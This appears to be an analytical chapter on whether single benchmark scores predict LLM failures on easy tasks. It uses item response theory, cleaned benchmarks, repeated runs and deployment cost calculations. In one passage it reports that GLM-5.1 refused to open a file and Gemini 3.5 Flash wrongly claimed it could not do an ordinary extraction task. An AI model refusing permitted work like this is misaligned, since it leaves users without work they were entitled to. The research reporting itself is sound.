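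### Seventy-one models on medical questions

The most detailed person-fit results for capable models come from the MEDIRT project. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 models 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 on each of 11 topics from the US medical licensing exam. They set randomness to zero and reasoning to low, and told the models to answer with a single letter. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each topic. GPT-5 had the highest average ability, 2.57, and got 74.5% of the questions right.

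Each model received a value of Z_h, another name for l_z, in each topic. Strong models' values mostly fell in the normal range, between −1.96 and 1.96. Values for weak models, those with abilities below −1, were much more spread out, and many more were strongly negative. Misfit occurred at every level of ability but was mainly a problem among weak models.

Much of the misfit among weak models came from correct answers to questions they were expected to miss. Weak models that solved three or more very hard questions in a topic (ones that fewer than 20% of models solved) mostly fell below the cutoff. Luo and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format, but lucky guesses are a simpler explanation. For a model with ability −1.5 and an item with b = 2 and a = 1.5, the two-parameter formula gives a 0.5% chance of success, while guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of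 the time.

The result for strong models supports the single score, since none of them behaves much like model B. It is weaker evidence about occasional failures, because each topic had only 31 to 69 questions after screening, and at about that length person fit would usually miss blind spots covering 3% of items. Analysts also commonly calculate Z_h without Snijders's correction, and if these figures lack it, they understate misfit most for the strongest models.

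### Worse on the easiest questions?

Luo and colleagues also sorted the questions into five tiers, from "extremely easy" to "extremely hard", by their difficulty for the models. GPT-5's success rate fell with each harder tier, to 65.8% on the hardest. OpenAI's codex-mini, a coding model that ranked third overall, got 98.1% of the easy questions right but only 88.5% of the extremely easy ones. The researchers list 16 of the 26 highest-ranked models as doing worse on the extremely easy tier than on the easy one. Thirteen of these gaps are under five percentage points, including one that rounds to zero.

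Whether chance could produce such gaps depends on how many questions were in each tier. The paper doesn't give these numbers, but the published percentages are consistent with 26, 52, 104 or 208 extremely easy questions, and with 208 easy ones, of which codex-mini would have missed four. The calculation below assumes 208 easy questions and gives the probability of a gap at least this large if codex-mini were equally likely to miss a question in either tier.

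| Extremely easy questions | Missed by codex-mini | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3 | 3% |
| 52 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 104 | 12 | Under 0.1% |
| 208 | 24 | Under 0.1% |

Codex-mini had the largest gap among the leading models listed, so its result needs to be more unlikely than usual to count as evidence. With 71 models, chance alone should produce about two results at the 3% level. The gap may be due to chance if there were only 26 extremely easy questions, but chance is a poor explanation if there were 104 or more. The smaller gaps are weak evidence in either case, since a gap of 1.9 points is a single question out of 52.

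It is also not very surprising that 16 of the 26 models did worse on the easier tier. When a model gets nearly everything right in both tiers, small differences will go either way about equally often, so we would expect about 13 models to do so by chance. Because the models answered the same questions, one or two faulty questions could also have lowered many of their scores at once.

Differences in discrimination could also produce the gap. Suppose the extremely easy questions resembled the item above with b = −2 and a = 0.5, and the easy ones resembled the item with b = −1 and a = 1.5. Codex-mini's average ability was 1.97, so the two-parameter formula would predict success rates of about 88% and 99%, almost exactly what it scored. Its failures would then fit a single ability. But the formula would also predict a gap of about nine points for GPT-5, which had none, so discrimination alone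 probably doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

Luo and colleagues call any model whose success rate rises from one tier to the next "difficulty-insensitive", and recommend extra testing before deployment. The advice is sensible, but the label is too broad. It covers codex-mini, models with gaps of half a point, and a small version of CodeLlama that got 9.6% of easy questions right and 13.7% of medium ones. CodeLlama's overall accuracy was 14.8%, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to give a readable answer. Luo and colleagues also attribute these models' errors to format sensitivity, but acknowledge elsewhere that the cause can't be determined from the pattern.

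The way the study selected questions may make the models look more orderly than they are. Before fitting the final models, Luo and colleagues removed every question that did not load clearly on its topic's main factor, which left 645 of the 1,100. This is standard practice when building a test, but it tends to remove questions on which success has little to do with ability. Those probably include easy questions that a few strong models fail for reasons specific to those models.

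With the screening, the fit correctly predicted 83.3% of withheld answers, up from 81.2%. That figure covers questions of every difficulty, so it is a poor measure of how well the fit predicts failures on easy ones. If strong models failed 3% of easy questions and the fit predicted no failures, it would still be correct on 97% of those answers. If those answers made up a fifth of the data, missing all the failures would lower the overall figure by only 0.6 points.

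### Smooth curves

*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that success follows difficulty, although its purpose was to shrink benchmarks by keeping only the most informative items. Part of its mathematical argument assumes that one ability governs all of a model's answers and that success becomes less likely as difficulty rises. Huang, Li and colleagues checked this with 20 models on each of four benchmarks: MMLU; its harder successor, MMLU-Pro; Winogrande, where models identify what a pronoun refers to; and HellaSwag, where they choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

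They estimated each item's difficulty from models' answers, ran each model repeatedly, and plotted its success rate against difficulty. The curves all had the same general shape, with high success on the easiest items, a drop around a point that depended on the model, and low success on the hardest items. The drop came at higher difficulties for stronger models, and none of the curves resembled model B's.

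This smooth curve supports the assumption that success falls with difficulty on average. Huang and colleagues also take it as support for a single ability, but a smooth curve can't establish that. Suppose half the items at each level of difficulty test language and half test mathematics. One model passes 99% of the easy language items and 91% of the easy mathematics items, and another does the reverse. Both pass 95% of the easy items overall, and their curves could match at every level of difficulty, even though they fail mostly different items.

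The curves are also moving averages, which smooth out individual failures. If a model failed a random 3% of easy items, its curve would start at 97% instead of 100%, which is hard to see on a graph running from 0 to 1. Average success can also fall smoothly across hundreds of items even when many individual items are out of order, so the result can be consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that stronger models did worse than weaker ones on about half of the items in GPQA.

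The method is also somewhat circular. When an item's difficulty comes from how often models fail it, most models are bound to pass the items labelled easy. ZipBench's fit describes each item with five numbers besides its difficulty, so in practice it did not rely on a single ability.

### An order that doesn't depend on the models

Analysts can avoid this circularity by taking the order of difficulty from people's answers. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments? (2025)* proposes two ways to do this. The first correlates the probability a model assigns to the right answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The second treats the model as a single test-taker and compares its probabilities with the curves from an IRT model fitted to people's answers.

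A simple version of this check is possible for one fairly recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Dutch word puzzles described earlier, its success rate rose at every step as the share of people who solved the puzzles rose. MEDIRT's newest models date from August 2025, and ZipBench appeared before the leading models of November 2026, so neither shows whether the answers of today's best models follow the order of difficulty as closely.

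A third option is to build the order into the problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, made 732 pairs of problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following. They took each easy problem from an existing benchmark and had GPT-4 draft a harder version, which people checked and corrected. Solving the harder version had to require everything needed for the easy one, plus something more. In one pair, the easy problem is to find the number of bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one is to find the number of windows if each bedroom has two.

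Anyone who can count the windows can count the bedrooms, so a person who solved the harder problem would fail the easy one only through carelessness. Yang and colleagues measured how far models meet this expectation with a consistency score, the chance that a model solves the easy problem in a pair given that it has solved the harder one:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

In this formula, aᵢ and bᵢ are the easy and hard problems in pair i, and P is the model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, which the researchers estimated from repeated attempts. They multiply the two chances in each pair because the model answers the problems in separate conversations, so one attempt can't affect the other. Dividing the sum of these products by the sum of its chances of solving the hard problems gives the probability that the model solves the easy problem in a pair when it has solved the hard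 one.

The consistency score is thus the model's average success rate on the easy problems, with more weight on pairs whose hard problem it solves more often. Suppose a model always solves the easy problem in one pair and solves the hard one 90% of the time, while in another pair it solves the easy one 50% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Its unweighted average on the easy problems is 75%, but its consistency score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 95%. A large gap between the two figures means that knowing the model solved a hard problem helps predict whether it will solve the easy one.

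For the strongest models of early 2024, the gap in mathematics was tiny. GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.2% of all the easy problems and 96.8% of those whose harder version it also solved. The last column of the table shows the proportion by which the failure rate on easy problems falls when we count only those whose harder version the model solved.

| Model and subject | Hard problems solved | Easy problems solved | Easy solved, given success on hard | Reduction in easy failures |
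|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Opus, mathematics | 93.7% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 80.8% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 39% |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 23.2% | 70.5% | 83.7% | 45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% | 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% | 48% |

Llama 2 failed many easy problems because it couldn't do that kind of problem, so solving the harder version was a useful sign that it could solve the easy one. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had few such failures, and most of their failures were on easy problems whose harder versions they could usually solve. The numbers are small, since GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 0.6 points is about two of the 298 mathematics pairs, but solving the harder problem didn't guarantee that either model would solve the easy one.

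More capable models were still more consistent overall. In programming, the rank correlation between accuracy on the hard problems and the consistency score was 0.80. But Yang and colleagues also compared each model with the best consistency they judged possible at its level of accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's programming score was 35% of the way from the lowest plausible score to the highest, while Llama 2 70B's was 82%. GPT-4 Turbo failed less often, but its failures followed the order of difficulty less closely than they could have. These percentages are rough because the upper limit is a rule of thumb.

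These results fit the two-parameter formula better than they fit common sense. Under local independence, once a model's ability is known, solving the window problem doesn't make it any more likely to solve the bedroom problem. GPT-4 Turbo failed 3.8% of the easy mathematics problems and 7.2% of the hard ones, so a defender of the single score can accept all the figures in the table and argue that failures increase with difficulty, as expected. An objector can reply that the harder problem contains the easy one, so a model that solves the harder problem has shown the ability needed for the easy one, yet still fails it about 3% of the time. More of the same ability may not prevent those failures.

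Yang and colleagues looked at cases in which GPT-4 was more likely to solve the harder problem than the easy one. In one, the easy problem included unneeded information, and GPT-4 reached the right answer but then spoiled it with an extra step. In others, it used Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's, took the cost of travel to mean the cost of the tickets, started counting from day 1 instead of day 0, or solved an equation incorrectly. The unneeded information resembles the red herrings in the economics experiment. The other mistakes look like carelessness, though a person would probably not make the same careless mistake on most attempts.

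## Are the easy failures real? Wrong answer keys, chance and small samples

When a capable model gets nearly every easy question right, a few faults in the test can account for most of its recorded failures. Suppose a model truly fails 1% of easy questions and another 3% have wrong answer keys. Its recorded failure rate will be about 4%, and three quarters of those failures will be false. Even with a correct key, the model may miss a question by chance and pass it on a second attempt. Or the question may be harder for models than estimated, because too few models answered it to give a good estimate.

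### Wrong answer keys

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks to see how many of the models' remaining errors were real. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, began with ten stalls and ended with twenty. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a model that makes no mistakes should score 100%.

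They then tested 24 models. The table shows results for four of the benchmarks, plus combined results for three sets of very simple arithmetic problems. SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems, SQuAD2.0 of questions about a passage of text, and Winograd of questions about what a pronoun refers to. The last column is the average number of errors divided by the number of questions left.

| Benchmark | Questions removed or corrected | Average errors per model, before | Average errors per model, after | Failure rate after cleaning |
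|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic (three sets) | 24 of 442 | about 7 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 1.6% |
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 1.9% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 90 of 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 6.0% |
| Winograd | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 7.7% |

Bad questions explain many apparent failures on easy tasks, but the share varies widely by benchmark. They caused about nine in ten of the apparent errors on simple arithmetic and three quarters of those on SVAMP, but only one in ten on Winograd.

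The arithmetic result supports the single score. After cleaning, 11 of the 24 models made no errors on the 421 remaining questions, and the failure rate across all 24 was 0.17%. That is close to the 0.25% that the two-parameter formula predicted for a strong model on an easy item. But 421 questions are too few to confirm such a low rate for any one model. A model that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that a model's rate is below 0.25% would take about 1,200 questions without an error.

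Most people would find the Winograd questions easy too, yet the same models failed them about 45 times as often. In one question, someone regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it" got full of ink. "It" refers to the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen. The answer key is right and the failure is real. Most models share this failure, though, so it fits the defence that some tasks are easy only for people.

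Other real failures occurred in only a few models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small often answered with the first of two events when asked which happened second. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and each of the three models failed over 85% of them, while some other models had no trouble. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737 school buses, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Wrong answer keys and bad luck can't explain these patterns, because the researchers built the new questions, knew the answers, and saw the failures recur on many of them.

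The cleaned results also support ability profiles. OpenAI's o3-mini missed 2 of 268 high-school mathematics questions and 35 of 164 SQuAD2.0 questions. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 21 of the same mathematics questions but only 3 of the SQuAD2.0 questions, so no single ranking of the two models would predict where each fails.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 fail such questions. The cleaning could also miss wrong answer keys, because nobody inspected a question if every model matched its key, so the number of bad questions is a minimum. Removing ambiguous questions is fair to the models, but real tasks are often ambiguous, so users may see higher failure rates than the cleaned ones. The hand checks seem careful. On 100 mathematics questions that experts had re-marked for a separate project,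 the hand-checked answers differed from the experts' only once, and the expert was wrong.

Land and Bikel offer a less laborious way to find bad keys, which they applied to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. They fit the four-parameter formula to each item twice, once with the ceiling on success set at 100%, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with it set at zero, so that stronger models match the key less often. If the second fit is better, the strong models are converging on a different answer, and the key is probably wrong. Of the items flagged this way, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These percentages are less certain than the hand checks, because GPT-5.4 classified the items by weighing the judgements of several strong models.

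The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. At the rates above, about 710 of those are bad, but so are about 550 of the items it didn't flag. Even a good detector like this one therefore misses roughly two in five bad items, and a model that never makes a mistake could still appear to fail a percent or two of the remaining questions.

But wrong keys mostly produce failures that strong models share, which a single score can already handle by treating the question as hard. Isolated failures are a bigger problem for a single score. If one strong model fails a question that ten others pass, a wrong key could explain the failure only if all ten gave the same wrong answer as the key. That can happen, since models often make the same mistakes, but most isolated failures are probably real or due to chance.

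### Slips and stable weaknesses

A single run can't separate those two causes. Two models could each fail 30 of 1,000 easy questions, one because it has a 3% chance of failing any question on any attempt, and the other because it always fails the same 30. If someone reruns just the 30 failed questions, the first model will fail about one of them again, while the second will fail all 30. This rerun takes little compute because it covers so few questions.

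The difference also matters to users. Asking the first model the same question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce its failure rate from 3% to about 0.3%, while the second model's rate would stay at 3%. METR's repeated runs on software tasks showed that real models repeat their failures more often than they would if the failures were independent.

A study of a clerical task shows both kinds of failure in newer models. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave 12 models a 60-question medical exam and asked them to extract eight details about each question, such as its type, chapter and number of marks. The models didn't have to answer the questions. Each model did the task three times through its public website in May and June 2026. An item counted as correct only if all eight details were right.

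| Model | Items returned | Correct, in completed runs | Correct, over all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 60 in every run | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | All 60 in two runs, none in one | 100% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | All 60 in two runs, none in one | 100% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | All 60 in one run, none in two | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 60 in every run | 25.6% | 25.6% |
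| Qwen 3.7 | Five or six in every run | 66.7% of those returned | 6.1% |

GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could clearly do the task but did not succeed in every run. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.7 each failed in much the same way every time. GPT-5.5 tended to shorten or reword each question's topics, which counted as an error under the strict marking, though some users might accept it. Qwen 3.7 stopped after the first few items, as if they were only an example.

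Zhang and colleagues argue that the three inconsistent models would have ranked among the best if each had been run only once. That is true only if the one run had succeeded. Two of Gemini 3.5 Flash's three runs would each have suggested that it couldn't do the task at all, so a single run can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

Several of these failures had little to do with ability. Kimi K2.6 reached its tool-use limit, GLM-5.1 refused to open the file, and Gemini 3.5 Flash said it was only a language model and couldn't do the task. A headline score measured under controlled conditions wouldn't predict such failures, but people using the websites would still encounter them.

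Three runs are also too few to prove that a model is reliable. A model that fails 63% of its runs would still have three perfect runs about 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's three perfect runs are encouraging, but they rule out only a very high rate of failed runs.

More runs of the same model can't reveal a wrong key, because the model will fail that question every time. If a model never passes a task in many trials, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises suspecting a broken task or marking program before concluding that the model is incapable. If other strong models reliably pass the question, the model probably has a real weakness. If they all fail it, a person needs to check the question, because it could be broken or, like the coffee question, merely hard for models.

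### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

Measuring a small chance of failure on one question takes many runs. Estimating a 3% failure rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 290 attempts. Multiple-choice questions sometimes allow a shortcut, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before one is chosen. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, uses the probability of the correct option in place of a right-or-wrong mark.

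Suppose two models both pick the right option, but one gives it a probability of 55% and the other 99%. Ordinary marking gives both of them 1, while the new method records 0.55 and 0.99. The equation for estimating ability stays the same, except that a model's mark on an item can now be any number from 0 to 1. On an easy item, a low mark can show that a model is close to failing even while it still answers correctly.

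In simulations that started with 100 models marked right or wrong, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities for the correct option gave slightly more precise item estimates than adding 100 more models marked right or wrong. The simulations assumed that these probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong marks and have the same average, but real data don't fully meet the second assumption. For 22 models with both kinds of record on MMLU, the average probability of the correct option was lower than the share of questions answered correctly, because a model that always picks its most probable option is marked right even when the correct option is only slightly more probable than the others.

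The method is also hard to use on leading models, where it would be most useful. Some companies don't release these probabilities. Most leading models also now reason before they answer, and their probabilities at the start don't show how likely they are to be right at the end. Evaluators therefore usually have to rely on repeated runs.

Probabilities and repeated runs make the record of each model more precise, but they don't add models to the sample. Estimating an item's difficulty requires comparing different models. In the simulations, the uncertainty in item estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it required four times as many models.

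### Many items and few models

AI benchmarks have thousands of questions but few models to answer them, the reverse of school exams. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) fitted its IRT-based method to only 12 models on 11 benchmarks, which contain 41,871 items according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Each item's estimated difficulty and discrimination therefore depended on 12 answers. In tests of people, samples below about 100 tend to give poor estimates, and even samples of 100 to 500 are enough only under favourable conditions.

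Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using simulations where the true values are known. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers under 18,000 sets of conditions, and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

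Models' abilities often don't follow a bell curve. If a sample contains a group of weak old models and a group of strong new ones, few models lie in between, so the difficulty of middling items is hard to estimate. Many models are also variants of one another, so they add less information than the same number of independent models would. Suppose 100 models come in 20 families of five, and answers to an item correlate at 0.5 within a family after allowing for ability. They then provide only about as much information for calibrating that item as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33 independent models. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by leaving out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar.

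Easy items are the hardest to calibrate because almost no model fails them. If every model passes an item, we know it is easy but not how easy. Any lower value of b makes a full set of passes more probable, so the estimate falls towards minus infinity. The table shows how quickly the problem grows. It assumes 100 independent models with normally distributed abilities and items with discrimination 1.5. It also assumes that the abilities and the discrimination are known, so the real errors would be larger.

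| Item difficulty (b) | Expected failures among 100 models | Chance that no model fails | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Almost zero | 0.16 |
| −2 | 10 | Almost zero | 0.25 |
| −3 | 3 | 6% | 0.42 |
| −4 | 0.7 | 49% | 0.80 |

With only 12 models, even an item with b = −2 would have no failures about 30% of the time. Analysts usually drop such items, because an item that every model passes can't show which model is better. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every text-generating language model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Dropping such items makes sense for comparing models or finding wrong keys, but it removes many of the items that matter most for predicting failures on easy tasks.

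Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their safety benchmarks by splitting the models at random into two halves and fitting each half separately. On average, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Much of their high discrimination was due to which models happened to be in the first half.

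The researchers then regularized the fit by adding a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely, so an item gets one only if the evidence is strong. The top items now kept 68% and 76% of their apparent discrimination in a new sample, which is much better but still a loss of about a quarter to a third.

Errors of this size can greatly change predictions about easy failures. For the item used earlier, with a = 1.5 and b = −2, a model with ability 2 should fail 0.25% of the time. That rate rises to 1.7% if the true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, and to 16% if it is 28%. The safety items whose discrimination estimates shrank so much were the most extreme of their kind, so the estimate for a typical item should be more stable. But predicting a failure rate of one in 400 requires much better estimates of discrimination than most AI benchmarks can provide.

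More models would help, but they can't make an item informative if success on it has little to do with ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* used about 6,500 entries for MMLU, many of them related models. The fit still gave zero discrimination to 121 of 270 high-school mathematics items, but to only 5 of 193 items in high-school government and politics. Difficulty is calculated by dividing by discrimination, so it becomes unstable when discrimination is close to zero.

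Small samples also distort model rankings, though less than they distort item estimates. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used IRT to estimate models' full scores from a small selection of items. In the worst case, the estimates reversed the full benchmark's order for 12% of model pairs. Reversals were more common among the better models, which are usually the ones buyers want to compare.

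### The same item in another language

If difficulty is a property of the item itself, a careful translation should be about as hard as the original. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with about 100 models on two translated benchmarks, one of grade-school mathematics and one based on MMLU. Some languages are harder for models overall, so they first adjusted for this, using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages as a common reference. They then checked whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than its English version.

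The share of MMLU items whose difficulty shifted by a statistically significant amount after translation was 21.0% in Spanish, 22.4% in French, 25.3% in German, 26.1% in Chinese, 26.6% in Japanese and 69.1% in Swahili. On the mathematics problems, the share ranged from 34% to 63%. The average size of the shift on MMLU, including items that didn't shift significantly, was 1.05 units in Spanish and 2.67 in Swahili. With a discrimination of 1, a model four units above an item's difficulty fails it 1.8% of the time. If translation makes the item 1.05 units harder, the failure rate rises to 5%, and at 2.67 units harder it rises to 21%. Some items become easier instead.

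Part of the Swahili figure may come from the method. Dhar and colleagues used a one-parameter formula, which assumes that all items discriminate equally. If models are much weaker in Swahili, their success rate should drop most on items that discriminate sharply, and this would appear in the formula as a change in difficulty. The study also included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle Swahili much better. But a fifth of items shifted even in Spanish, a language for which models have plenty of training text. Difficulty estimated from English answers is therefore a poor guide to which easy items a model will fail in another language.

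The study also shows how much estimates can depend on the software. When the researchers fitted the two-parameter formula to the same answers in two ways, the two sets of discriminations had an average rank correlation of only 0.13. One method, a fast approximation, had pushed them towards zero. For difficulty in the one-parameter formula, the correlation between the two methods was 0.93. Difficulty estimates are therefore much safer to use than discrimination estimates, at least for ranking items from easiest to hardest.

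### Which findings hold up

The general factor in benchmark totals is fairly safe, because totals don't depend on estimates for individual items, and a few wrong answer keys barely change them. The finding that models fail more often on harder items is also safe, because it appears with several measures of difficulty, including some that come from people.

Some failures on easy tasks are also clearly real. The questions about which event happened second, the rounding error and the edited puzzles all had known answers and produced repeated failures. Those failures don't depend on an IRT fit, so a small calibration sample can't explain them. However, they occurred in models from 2025 or earlier and don't show how common such weaknesses are now.

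The evidence for the newest models is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 4.7% of its attempts at the 57 Dutch word puzzles that all three people had solved, which is equivalent to failing fewer than three of the puzzles every time. Two or three bad puzzles could therefore account for almost the whole failure rate. The researchers' checks make this less likely but don't rule it out. Bad questions could also explain GPT-4 Turbo's failures on 3.8% of easy mathematics problems, because they were at least that common in the SVAMP and GSM8K samples before cleaning. MEDIRT's small gaps between easy and extremely easy questions are even weaker evidence, since one bad question or small chance variation could produce them.

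Errors in the item estimates affect person fit less than they affect predicted failure rates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit with the regularized fit and set the cutoff using real, unaltered models. Such errors would therefore make altered models harder to detect, but wouldn't greatly increase false alarms. They would directly affect a prediction that a strong model will fail 0.25% of easy items, because that prediction depends on the difficulty and discrimination of items that almost no model fails. Counting a model's errors on easy questions that people have checked is a much better guide to how often it fails them.

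## What a headline score can support in a deployment decision

A company deploying AI has to choose a model and decide which of the model's work can go out unchecked. A headline score helps with the choice, because models that score higher do better on most tasks. But it doesn't show how often the chosen model fails at easy tasks, which the company needs to know before letting that work go out unchecked.

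### Two models and 10,000 tasks a day

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks a day, of which 9,800 are easy and 200 are hard. Model A, which has the higher headline score, fails 0.2% of the easy tasks and solves 70% of the hard ones. Model B fails 0.01% of the easy tasks and solves 50% of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks failed per day | 19.6 | 1.0 |
| Hard tasks solved per day | 140 | 100 |
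| Share of all tasks done correctly | 99.2% | 99.0% |

A would score higher even on a benchmark that copied this workload exactly. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much harm the errors do. Assume that staff check every hard task, so a failure there only loses the benefit of a solution, while errors on easy tasks go unnoticed. A solves 40 more hard tasks a day than B but makes 18.6 more errors on easy ones. A is therefore better if the harm from an easy error is less than about 2.15 times the value of a solved hard task (40/18.6). The company should choose A if the easy tasks are sorting newsletters and each solved hard task saves an analyst a day's work, but B if the easy tasks are copying drug doses.

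Which model is better also depends on the mix of tasks. If an error on an easy task does five times as much harm as solving a hard task does good, B is better for this workload, where 2% of tasks are hard, but A becomes better once hard tasks exceed about 4.5%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that rankings of AI agents and decisions about deploying them vary with the sample of tasks and its mix of difficulty.

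The company could also use both models. If staff can tell easy tasks from hard ones, they can send the easy ones to B and the hard ones to A, which would result in about one error on easy tasks and 140 solved hard tasks a day. But the sorting has to be very accurate, because if just two hard tasks a day are sent to B by mistake, B will fail one of them on average, which doubles the number of unnoticed errors.

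Another option is to check A's work on easy tasks. At a failure rate of 0.2%, someone has to check 500 tasks on average to find one error, compared with 10,000 for B. If each check costs 50 cents, checking A's work saves money when an error costs more than $250. For B, the threshold is $5,000.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

These calculations need failure rates, and it takes many trials to measure such low ones. If a model fails each task with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after a clean run is the value that makes this chance 5%:

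(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Claim to support | Clean trials needed | Chance that A has a clean run | Chance that B has a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
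| Fails less than 1% | 300 | 55% | 97% |
| Fails less than 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.2% | 74% |
| Fails less than 0.02% | 15,000 | Almost zero | 22% |

The 3,000-trial test would almost certainly reject A, as it should. But B would also fail at least one trial about a quarter of the time, even though its true failure rate is a tenth of the maximum the claim allows. One failure doesn't refute the claim, but supporting it would then take about 4,700 trials in total, or about 6,300 if there were two failures.

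The trials also have to be independent and come from the real workload. Running 1,000 tasks three times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent trials, because models tend to repeat their failures. A clean run on easy benchmark questions is weak evidence of how a model will handle a company's invoices. If graders miss a fifth of the errors, the company needs about 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000.

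A model with a low average failure rate can still fail every task in a small group. Suppose a model always misreads one date format, which appears in 0.05% of the easy tasks, or about five a day. A random sample of 3,000 easy tasks has a 22% chance of including none of them. The model's true overall failure rate could be below 0.1% while every customer who used that format got a wrong result. If errors on some kind of task are especially damaging, the company should sample that kind separately.

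### What average quality leaves out

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an economic theory of why a good average can mislead users. It places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and these numbers follow a random path along the line, so the answers to distant tasks usually differ more. The AI has the exact answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two neighbouring points, it makes the best estimate it can from the answers at both. In a gap of length X, its expected squared error is zero at the ends, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average.

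A user who relies on the AI for a task gains 1 − (expected squared error / q), where q is larger when errors do less harm, while a user who doesn't rely on it gains nothing. Users know how accurate the AI is on average, but not how accurate it is on a particular task.

Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so users encounter long gaps more often. Gans compares this to walking across a bridge that alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The spans average 5 metres, but people spend 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. When the points are randomly scattered, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. The average error is then 1/(3λ), and relying on the AI for everything is worthwhile only if q is at least that large.

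A benchmark with one question from each gap would understate that error by half. If q lies between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ), a company relying on such a benchmark would adopt an AI that makes its staff worse off on average. The company can avoid this discrepancy by drawing its test tasks from its real workload, which the rule of three also requires.

In this theory, users can judge from average quality whether using the AI for everything is worthwhile, but not which tasks to hold back. That knowledge can be worth a lot. When q is 1/(3λ), a user gains nothing on average by using the AI for everything, but Gans's formulas imply that a user who could see the expected error on each task would use it for about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of what an error-free AI would provide. The knowledge is worth most at this break-even point, because few tasks are worth delegating to a much worse AI and few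 are worth holding back from a much better one.

Users mostly have to learn where an AI makes errors by checking its work. Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks differ in many ways, because each check is informative only about similar tasks. Cautious users may also never find out that a newer version can do the kinds of task an older version failed, because they no longer give it those tasks.

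Gans also considers users for whom large errors are disproportionately harmful. They may have to choose between an AI with a lower average error and one with fewer very large errors. The first is the better choice when q is above a certain level, and the second is better when q is below it. The choice between A and B similarly depends on how much harm an error does, although the large errors Gans considers need not be on easy tasks.

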